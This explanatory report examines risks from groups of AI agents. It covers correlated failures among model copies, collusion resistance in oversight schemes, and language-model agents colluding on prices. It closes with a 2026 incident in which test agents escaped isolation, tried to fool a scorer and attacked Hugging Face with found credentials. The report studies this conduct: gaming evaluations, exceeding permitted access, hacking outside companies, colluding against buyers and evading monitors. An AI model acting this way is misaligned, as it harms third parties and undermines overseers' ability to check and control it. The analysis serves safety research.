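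Opus 4.5, a newer model also from 2025, did much better. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with it and calculated how far the organisations' ethics scores fell below those of single agents.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap almost disappeared, and so did the organisations' lead on business goals. This suggests that much of that lead had come from solutions the newer model doesn't produce. In the news task, single agents and organisations became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap didn't change.

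Results for other developers' models were less clear. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organisation, and the two scores differed in only some scenarios. GPT-5-mini's organisations had trouble even formatting their emails. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that the gap exists in some realistic settings.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the agents interacting. A single agent saw the whole problem, while each member of an organisation saw only part of it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of interaction from the effect of dividing the work. A single agent given the same subtasks one at a time, with no memory of the earlier ones, might have dropped the same ethical constraints.

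The study partly answers Richard Ngo, who had seen little compelling explanation of how multiple aligned AIs could interact badly. Agents that behaved well alone produced harmful plans together, and the transcripts suggest why. Someone who would put single-system safety first can reply that an agent that ignores a colleague's ethical warning isn't well aligned, and can cite Opus 4.5 in support. The news task is harder to explain that way, because the newer model behaved better alone but the gap between it and its organisations was just as large.

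### When copies fail together

Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of tests. The score would be the same whether each copy had a 1% chance of erring in any situation, independently of the others, or every copy erred in the same 1% of situations and no others.

If 100 copies of an agent with a 1% error rate face the same situation and err independently, typically about one will make a mistake, and any of the other 99 might notice it. If they all err together, there will usually be no mistakes, but one time in a hundred all 100 will make the same mistake and none will be in a position to object.

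Most real groups probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *n* be the number of agents and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Then

effective number of independent agents = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to 100 / 10.9, or about 9. The average error rate of the 100 agents varies from one situation to the next as much as the average of 9 independent agents would. Adding agents hardly helps, since 1,000 with the same correlation still count as fewer than 10. Pollsters face the same problem when they interview several people in each household, because relatives tend to have similar opinions.

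Correlation makes the number of mistakes vary more but doesn't change the average. If each agent errs 5% of the time, 100 agents make five mistakes on average, whatever *r* is. But the standard deviation rises from about 2 when the agents are independent to about 7 when *r* is 0.1, so periods with very few mistakes and periods with very many both become more common.

Correlation also weakens safeguards that rely on one agent to check another. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws. If their errors are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of flaws get past both. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% get past both, so adding the second reviewer helps much less.

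The formula summarises a group with one average correlation, which can be low even if every copy fails in some rare situation. The value of *r* also depends on the kind of error and on how similar the agents' instructions and surroundings are, so a developer can't measure it once and use it everywhere.

Anthropic found strong conformity among copies of its models, though it didn't calculate *r*. When 30 agents running on one model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two of the 30 agents picked at random would have chosen the same name at least 35% of the time. In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

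Agents in another swarm had instructions to work together and each make something impressive. More than half chose one of two standard programming projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another.

Agents that choose the same branch name do little damage, but agents that choose the same strategy for using a scarce resource can do a lot. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. As with the blood reserve, each agent's approach might have worked if it had been the only agent. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that this would depend on their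 instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

These experiments probably exaggerate how alike agents will be in ordinary use. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would, but its examples include no comparable groups of people.

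Anderson thinks correlated failure adds to the danger of models that misbehave only in certain contexts, because many copies could enter such a context together. If all of a laboratory's agents work in one code repository, for example, something in that repository might make them all misbehave. Bad behaviour can also spread from agent to agent. Researchers often worry about a model that secretly pursues one goal wherever it is used, but a developer who argues that its models are safe because they have no such goal would have overlooked misbehaviour that depends on context.

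Anderson accepts that such failures are less dangerous than deliberate plotting by many agents, but thinks laboratories underestimate them. He recommends monitoring a group with a model that differs from those in it, ideally one from a different model family.

Developers could do much of the necessary testing without letting agents interact. They could give many isolated copies of an agent the same situation and record how often the copies fail together, a modest extension of single-system testing. But they would need to run the agents together to learn what a shared failure does to a market or a job queue, and whether the agents can recover from it.

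### Untrusted systems that check one another

If copies tend to fail together, it makes sense to build groups whose members are as different as possible. Eric Drexler has argued that such groups could make even untrustworthy AI useful. His *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) rejects the common assumption that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one. He thought this assumption had led researchers to dismiss promising approaches to safety, and that only something close to a theorem could justify dismissing them.

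Drexler argues that collusion gets harder as systems grow in number and differ more in what they know and do. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he restates the argument and asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligence. For example, developers could ask several systems to design a vaccine factory and others to look for flaws in the designs. They could reward each reviewer for finding real flaws, hide the other reviewers' identities from it, and erase its memory afterwards. A reviewer that covered for a bad design would give up a reward without knowing whether anyone would return the favour.

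Variety among AI systems makes collusion harder to hide because a single honest report can expose a plot. Suppose each of 20 systems has an independent 10% chance of exposing a plot. The plot then stays secret about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If the 20 systems are copies that always make the same decision, it stays secret 90% of the time.

The usual reply is that AI systems much smarter than people would notice that they could all do better by cooperating, and would find a way to do so. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* describes how they might do this without exchanging messages. Better reasoners make fewer mistakes, so as AI systems improve, they should reason more and more alike. Each system can then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. If it decides to join a conspiracy and share the gains fairly, it can expect the others to decide the same. People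 can't take part in the deal because they can't predict the systems well enough.

The fishery payoffs show how much similarity this requires. Suppose an agent believes the other will make the same choice as itself with probability *p*. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 1 × *p* − 0.5 × (1 − *p*), and taking has an expected payoff of 0 × *p* + 1.5 × (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above two-thirds. The agents don't have to be identical or care about each other.

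The calculation works only if the agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the other will do. An agent that regards the other's choice as fixed will still take all it can, because it then gets more whatever the other does. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is correct, and developers can't yet be sure which one their future systems will use.

The evidence from today's agents is mixed. Anthropic had copies of a model play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk. The copies all settled on the same strategy, then defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Similar agents may therefore behave alike without cooperating, and their similarity can even make cooperation collapse all at once. In Anthropic's pricing game, though, agents matched one another's prices without a private channel. Neither result is much evidence about superintelligent systems,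 the subject of the reply to Drexler.

*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* also gives a simpler argument that doesn't depend on similar reasoning. Two rival colonial powers may hate each other more than they dislike the people whose land they want. A clever local leader could try to play them off against each other, but the colonisers meet far more often and understand each other far better, so they have many more chances to reach a deal, and they divide the land between them. Superintelligent systems might exclude people from their bargains for the same reason.

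That is a serious objection to any scheme in which AI systems can talk freely to each other and people check on them only occasionally. It is weaker against Drexler's schemes, which would restrict communication and give each system a limited task. A system that answers one question and then stops may have no long-term goal that a conspiracy would serve. But companies want agents that remember past work, talk to one another and pursue goals for weeks, so the safest arrangements may be hard to sell.

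Drexler's argument is therefore more convincing for a large and varied group with carefully designed roles than for two similar systems that interact repeatedly, though most companies find it easier to run many copies of one model.

### Whether copies are one system or many

Some arguments about AI takeover treat many copies of an AI as a single force. Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with human-like skills could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, if there were as many of them as humans. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that this assumes the systems can all coordinate fluidly.

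How we should count copies of an agent depends on why we are counting them. If a hundred copies each draw from a blood reserve, they make a hundred withdrawals, however alike they are. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much checking as nine independent agents. Copies may also pursue different goals. When Anthropic gave copies of one model conflicting instructions, they sabotaged each other's work.

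The case for putting single-system safety first is stronger to the extent that copies of a model behave as one system. Fixing a flaw in the model fixes it in every copy, and a developer can learn a lot by testing the model in many situations, including alongside its own copies. But similar copies are poor monitors of one another, so if single-system training fell short, the developer could rely less on them to catch the resulting problems.

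The more that copies of a model behave as separate agents, the more coordination needs its own research. Separate agents can get in each other's way, drop constraints when they divide a task, or bargain at other people's expense, and tests of a single agent will miss much of this. Separate behavior is also the more hopeful possibility for Drexler, because agents that can disagree can expose one another.

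Neither answer gives much support to the view that the concern is premature. People who hold that view can fairly say that today's agents are too clumsy for an elaborate conspiracy, but the agents that made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted blocked the system without conspiring or having any skill at working together.

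## Whether AI agents collude on prices without being told to

Agents can flood a job queue without any skill at working together, but to collude on prices, each seller has to pass up a profit it could make today by undercutting the others. Researchers have measured collusion best in pricing, because economists can calculate what the price would be if nobody colluded. In the main experiments, researchers told each agent to make money for its own firm and said nothing about cooperating with rivals.

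### When undercutting doesn't pay

The standard model is the repeated Bertrand game. In each round, sellers of identical goods set their prices at the same time, and all the buyers go to the seller with the lowest price, or split equally among sellers who tie for it. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per item, 100 buyers each want one item, and the sellers have settled on a price of 20. Together they make 100 × (20 − 10) = 1,000 a round, or about 333 each.

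A seller that cuts its price to 19.99 gets all 100 buyers and makes almost 1,000, about 667 more than its share. If the sellers meet only once, each will reason this way and the price will fall to about 10. If they meet repeatedly, the others can retaliate. The simplest way is a "grim trigger", in which rivals respond to a single cut by charging 10 forever, so nobody makes a profit again. The seller that cut its price gains 667 once and then loses 333 in every later round.

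Whether cheating pays depends on how much a seller cares about later rounds. Let the discount factor, δ, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller with a δ of 0 cares only about today, and a seller with a δ close to 1 is very patient. With *n* sellers, keeping to the agreed price is worth

(1,000/*n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (1,000/*n*) / (1 − δ)

Undercutting is worth 1,000 now and nothing afterwards. A seller will therefore keep to the price if (1,000/*n*) / (1 − δ) is at least 1,000, which simplifies to

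δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

| Sellers | Profit of each seller per round | Extra profit from undercutting once | Lowest δ at which collusion holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 333 | 667 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 200 | 800 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 125 | 875 | 0.875 |

The 1,000 cancels out, so the cost, the agreed price and the number of buyers make no difference. Collusion gets harder as sellers join, because each has a smaller share to lose and can take a larger share from the others by undercutting them.

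Impatience alone would rarely stop software from colluding. A firm that changes its prices daily and discounts future profits at 10% a year has a δ of about 0.9997. Slow detection of price cuts is a bigger obstacle. If rivals take *k* rounds to notice a cut, the firm that made it keeps the whole market for all *k* rounds, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With three sellers, a delay of five rounds instead of one raises the lowest δ that can sustain collusion from 0.67 to 0.92.

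The formula shows when collusion can last, but not whether it will start. Charging 10 in every round is also stable, however patient the sellers are, because no seller can gain by changing its price alone. Sellers that can't talk have to reach the higher price by watching one another, and we need experiments to learn whether AI agents manage this.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). It used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a score for each price in each situation. Competition was weaker than in the market above because the goods differed a little, so a seller that charged slightly more lost only some of its buyers. The competitive price was about 47% above cost, and a monopolist owning both firms would have chosen a markup about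 twice as large.

Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only what both firms had charged in the previous round. That made 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and 225 × 15 = 3,375 scores to learn. After each round a program updated one of them:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. Calvano and colleagues ended a session when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and they ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

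They measured the result with a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain ranges from 0% under full competition to 100% when the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. Two programs achieved gains between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning speeds and amounts of experimentation. At the settings that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

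High profits don't prove collusion, because programs that have failed to learn how to compete will also charge too much. Earlier researchers had found high prices among programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so they couldn't have been rewarding or punishing each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round and recorded how the other responded. From a starting price of 1.78, the other program typically dropped to about 1.54 in the next round. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut lowered the first program's long-run profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

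The programs never used a grim trigger. With one, the first random experiment by either program would have started a price war that neither could easily end.

Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that collusion needs. In their market, a grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price only if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.4. When they set δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the spacing of the available prices alone could account for a gain of 12%. Programs without memory also priced almost competitively. If the high prices had come from a failure to learn, they would have persisted in both tests. However, the gain rose slightly again as δ fell towards zero, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on how fast the programs learned. Failure to learn therefore probably explains a little of what they saw, but not the high prices among patient programs.

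Critics have a stronger objection that the programs learn too slowly. With settings in the middle of the range, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. A shop that changed its price once a day would need about 2,300 years, and one that changed it every minute would need 19 months. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, but they accept that the time scale is an open issue. Den Boer and colleagues, among others, doubt that firms would adopt such programs, which are costly to train and which a cleverer rival might exploit. Firms could train them in a simulation first, although collusion learned that way may not carry over to a real market.

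Trying many learning speeds doesn't answer the earlier objection that slightly better-informed programs might compete, but the result did hold under some other changes. The profit gain was still 71% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, and 70% to 80% when demand varied randomly, depending on how much it varied. But the firms still used the same kind of program, which is a strong assumption about real competitors.

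### Petrol stations in Germany

The most relevant field evidence is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024). Its main finding, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), was that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

Margins rose only when a station's rivals also adopted the software, which suggests that the programs were responding to one another. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a station should have gained from adopting it alone. The evidence comes close to a comparison of isolated and interacting agents, which most research on groups of agents lacks.

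However, it can't show how the programs kept margins up. Nobody could force one station to cut its price and record the response, as Calvano and colleagues did in simulation, and firms seldom disclose how their software works. The pattern could come from programs that had learned to punish price cuts or from programs written to match a rival's price. Markets where every station adopts the software may also differ from other markets in ways that affect margins.

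Other field evidence is harder to interpret. Markups have grown faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, according to Adams and colleagues (2026), but a firm can raise its markup without colluding with its rivals.

### Language models without the training

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, because they already have general knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. Fish and colleagues told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't tell it how demand worked or that its rival was a computer. The agents could communicate only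 through their prices.

Prices ended up above the competitive level. Since this took 300 rounds at most, it removes the objection about training time.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In the first, they told the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and noted that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but much higher with the first, where the firms earned close to monopoly profits. Some agents given the first version even charged more than a monopolist would, which reduces profits even when firms collude.

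The results are so sensitive to wording that they may reveal little about what agents will do in a real shop. That sensitivity is also a risk, because neither version of the prompt mentioned collusion, and a shopkeeper choosing between them would have no reason to expect one to cost customers more. Asking the model wouldn't reveal the problem either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead them into a cartel, it answered that it wouldn't, which a safety test that questioned one model by itself would have recorded as a good answer.

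It is less clear that these agents had a strategy of punishing price cuts. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. So the plans influence prices, and concern about price wars is part of the reason prices stay high.

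The retaliation was mild. When a rival's price was lower by 1, agents with the profitability instructions charged about 0.10 less in the next round, and agents with the other instructions charged about 0.02 less. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price by 0.35, from 1.78 to 1.43, the other cut its own by about 0.23. The comparison is rough, because Fish and colleagues measured responses to ordinary price fluctuations, not forced cuts. Still, it suggests that the GPT-4 agents avoided price wars partly because they had read that price wars are ruinous, and only partly because their rival retaliated against lower prices.

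Buyers pay the same in both cases, but the difference affects how long the high prices would last. An agent that overestimates the danger might start competing once it noticed that small price cuts went almost unpunished, and a newer model should be better at noticing this. But in a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model run at high reasoning effort, so better reasoning didn't restore competition, at least in this market.

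### Sellers that differ

Most of these experiments use near-identical agents, whereas real firms differ in their software, their data and how far ahead they plan. Fish and colleagues found that their results still held when demand was unequal and when the pricing agents differed in some ways. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences more systematically, using DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose parameters are public. They made agents patient or short-sighted by instructing them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

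| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| An agent with more market data and one with less | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
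| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The model priced competitively when it had no future profits to protect, both in the short-sighted pair and in one-off games, where its prices came within 5% of what theory predicts. This makes it hard to attribute the 22% to a failure to learn how to compete.

The effect of unequal data fits the earlier formula. A seller that can't see its rivals' past prices is slow to notice and punish a price cut, which makes cheating more profitable. The result for three sellers is more surprising, because the condition for collusion is stricter with three than with two. One possible reason is that an extra seller lowers the competitive price, which leaves more room for prices to rise above it. Three agents also took longer than two to settle on a high price, and five never sustained one before the experiment ended.

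Keppo and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the main tests with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI, and found that its agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. A firm could add such an instruction, but one that profits from high prices has little reason to.

The objection about identical sellers is therefore strong, since differences that are common in real markets removed more than half of the price increase. But the remaining 7% or 10% would still matter to buyers, and the differences may shrink. If most shops rent their agents from the same few developers and give them similar instructions, the market will look more like the experiment with two patient copies. Differences also don't always keep prices down. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the larger model took the lead, the smaller one followed, and prices ended up almost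 as high as with two equals.

Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that the firms came to specialise in different goods, which reduced the competition each faced, although they could not communicate directly. It also describes work by Affonso (2026) on collusion between a sales platform and its sellers. The two sides separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' shopping agents.

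### Agents that can talk

Real agents can often communicate, which makes it much easier for them to settle on a price. In August 2026, Anthropic described a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents bought goods at a wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the researchers gave them a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

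This is clear evidence that agents will propose a cartel without anyone suggesting it, but weaker evidence about the harm, because Anthropic doesn't report profits, prices or the number of runs for the game. Agreeing on a minimum price is also easier than keeping to it. If eight sellers agreed on a price of 20, as in the earlier example, each could make an extra 875 by cheating once.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the agents and reports that they still colluded, using a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Matching prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, because identical sellers in a fully competitive Bertrand game also charge the same price, which is about 10. To tell whether the matching hurt buyers, we would need to know how far above 10 the price was.

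The results for larger groups seem to conflict. The DeepSeek agents failed to sustain high prices in groups of five, while Anthropic saw collusion in games with up to eight sellers. Messages between agents may explain some of the difference. In theory, agents that can discuss a price don't have to find it by trial and error, and other agents have used messages this way, as in a vending-machine simulation that Andon Labs ran in 2026. But Anthropic also used different models in a different market, and it reports collusion without messages too. Running the same agents at each group size, with and without messages, would show how much messaging adds.

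### Teams that are supposed to cooperate

In COLOSSEUM, Nakamura and colleagues gave two members of a cooperating team a private channel. The study is a useful contrast because teammates, unlike rival shops, have no obvious motive to collude.

In teams with ordinary instructions, Nakamura and colleagues tested how giving a randomly chosen pair of agents a private channel changed the average results across all 19 models. They kept the tasks and instructions the same and presented the private channel no differently from the public one. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. The score for collusive messages rose by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The channel therefore changed the agents' messages without reliably changing their actions. Even the change in messages may be fairly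 innocent, since a 2 on one of the judging model's scales means mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation".

GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. When Nakamura and colleagues ran it 50 times in each condition, the pair's advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They had picked this model because it had already shown a large effect, and they treat the result as exploratory. Among 19 models, a few will show large effects by luck, so researchers should repeat the test on models chosen in advance.

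It is much easier to get AI agents to collude by telling them to, but they still need the means to do it. In a simulated hospital group, Nakamura and colleagues instructed some pairs of agents to damage the group's overall performance. Pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies raised the performance shortfall from a baseline of 0.04–0.09 to 0.16–0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of ordinary departments did less damage because they controlled less. In a separate test where agents divided up software tasks, a pair gained less of an advantage when explicitly encouraged to deceive than when simply told to maximise its joint reward.

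Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied instructed collusion on a larger scale in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*. They put 100 malicious agents among 900 ordinary ones on a simulated social network and gave the malicious ones the shared goal of spreading misinformation. In another simulation, their goal was to commit fraud in online shopping. Groups whose members watched and imitated one another did more harm than groups that took orders from a leader. When the platform put warning labels on misleading posts, the malicious agents wrote subtler ones.

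Ren and colleagues also varied the number of malicious agents while keeping their total activity constant. Adding one malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, but adding more than ten increased it significantly, which suggests that many accounts can do more damage than one equally active account. These results are useful to a platform that expects criminals to deploy agents in groups. They don't show how often agents would form such groups unasked, because Ren and colleagues gave the agents their malicious goal.

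### Outside markets

The contrast between shops and teams suggests that motive strongly affects whether agents collude. Nobody told the pricing agents to collude, but their instructions gave them a goal that collusion serves. The ordinary instructions in COLOSSEUM gave the pair no such goal, and the evidence of harmful action mostly disappeared. The pricing experiments are therefore a poor basis for predicting that agents will conspire whenever they can talk, and a better one for predicting what they will do when each gains by competing less with the others.

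Developers can create such motives by accident. Suppose two agents take turns writing code and reviewing it, and each earns a reward whenever its own code passes. The reviewer also earns a reward of 5 for reporting a flaw. If it stays silent, the other agent will overlook flaws in its code in return, which is worth 1 in each later round. With a discount factor of δ, silence is worthwhile if δ + δ² + … is at least 5, or δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. The same condition applies to a cartel of six sellers, because each gives up an immediate gain of 5 times its share of the profit by not undercutting the others.

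The calculation also suggests that the developer could reward reported flaws more, assign reviewers at random so that the same two agents seldom meet again, or, as Eric Drexler recommends, erase the agents' memory between reviews. In the Q-learning experiments, programs without memory priced almost competitively, which supports erasing memory. This may work less well on language models, because they have already read about price wars and professional courtesy in training. An agent can therefore avoid starting a price war in the first round, before it has any history with its rival, and might review a colleague leniently even if the two have never met.

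Choosing a different monitor could also help, but a smaller version of the same model may not be different enough. In the pricing results, the larger and smaller DeepSeek models sustained high prices together, while agents paired with a completely different kind of program mostly failed to. Reviewing code isn't the same as setting prices, so developers would have to test whether this holds for the monitoring task.

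The pricing experiments expose a gap in single-system testing. A tester who ran a pricing agent alone, or in a one-off game, would see it price sensibly, because the high prices appear only when it competes with another seller repeatedly.

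## What the 2026 incidents and swarm experiments show

In the pricing experiments, researchers could force one seller to cut its price and see how its rival responded. Nobody can rerun the 2026 incidents that way. We know a good deal about what the agents did together but very little about what each would have done alone, so it is hard to tell whether the group failed or many agents failed individually in the same place.

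Running many agents can make an incident likely even if they never interact. The 100 isolated agents described earlier each had a 1% chance of failing, which gave a 63% chance of at least one failure. With many more agents, an incident is almost certain even if each agent is much safer. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 isolated agents, each with a one in 1,000 chance of attacking an outside company. On average, 20 would attack, and the chance that none would is about two in a billion.

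When several agents attack a company, knowing when they joined in and whether they did anything that would have been pointless for an agent working alone helps show whether they interacted. The fact that they attacked isn't evidence of interaction on its own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published the most detailed outside account of the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote its own report, but METR didn't see it before publication or check its claims.

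On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software using one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some, usually ones with impossible tasks, discovered the others while looking for a way to cheat. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board to send over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

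Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. METR believes they could have gotten perfect scores just by submitting those answers. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI was running no such check.

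The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. Anderson described the swarm's goal as getting the answers to its test, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Its investigators had an AI model label the reasons for joining that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents, all of which joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
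|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. Still, nearly every agent had a reason that would also have applied if it had worked alone, while only a minority mentioned an assignment or a wish to help. One agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds but continued, giving both kinds of reason: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

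The timing suggests that contact mattered more than these reasons imply. The agent that started the board had come across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. Another agent took up the search, found credentials on 10 July, and early the next morning found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack at that point, and the share soon rose above 90%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined it.

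Independent decisions by isolated agents wouldn't cluster like that. The new batches of agents OpenAI launched around this time can't explain why agents already running changed course. The kind of influence is less clear. An agent might have joined because its peers had, or it might have already wanted to look inside Hugging Face and started once somebody posted a method that worked.

### How the agents divided the work

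Nobody at OpenAI assigned the agents roles. The agent that started the board was stuck on an impossible task and asked for help. About ten hours later, a newer agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the newer agent eventually sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the newer agent.

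Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, including the one that had first managed to run its own code on the company's servers. Agents seem to have become leaders by having a large budget or making a breakthrough. Others then accepted assignments from them, which METR thinks they may have taken as instructions. One researcher noted that this could be because the agents were trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

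The agents also developed rules for shared work, such as naming an owner, placing a hold on changes and allowing vetoes. These worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another asked whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea after a second agent, the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed it as social engineering. Agents sometimes restrained one another, although METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what they did.

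Self-sacrifice is the hardest behavior to explain as individual failure, because an isolated agent would have had no reason for it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to gain information that only other agents could use. Some looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

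But the volunteers often had little to lose, because many believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer to their task. In a large group, even slight concern for others is then enough to make helping worthwhile. Suppose an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing and thinks an experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, or three extra passes on average. If it values another agent's pass at only 1% of its own, helping is worth 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 to it, more than the 0.02 it loses.

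This differs from the pricing experiments, where each seller colluded because it expected to earn more. The agents on the board could have left the shared work to others, but METR noticed no such free-riding.

METR judged that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But the agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and it is unclear how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

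### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models with reduced refusals. It had also turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests, and METR thinks these classifiers would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Someone who puts single-system safety first can therefore argue that the incident mostly shows what happens when a developer removes ordinary safeguards from agents skilled at hacking. That seems a fair point about how likely a similar attack is among released products. But it doesn't tell us whether the agents would have behaved better if each had worked alone, since they would have lacked the safeguards then too.

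The investigators were two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from the report, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern and how the behavior had arisen in training. The investigators say OpenAI was forthcoming and twice invited them back to look at more data. But they couldn't run the main model themselves, so they couldn't repeat the events with one condition changed.

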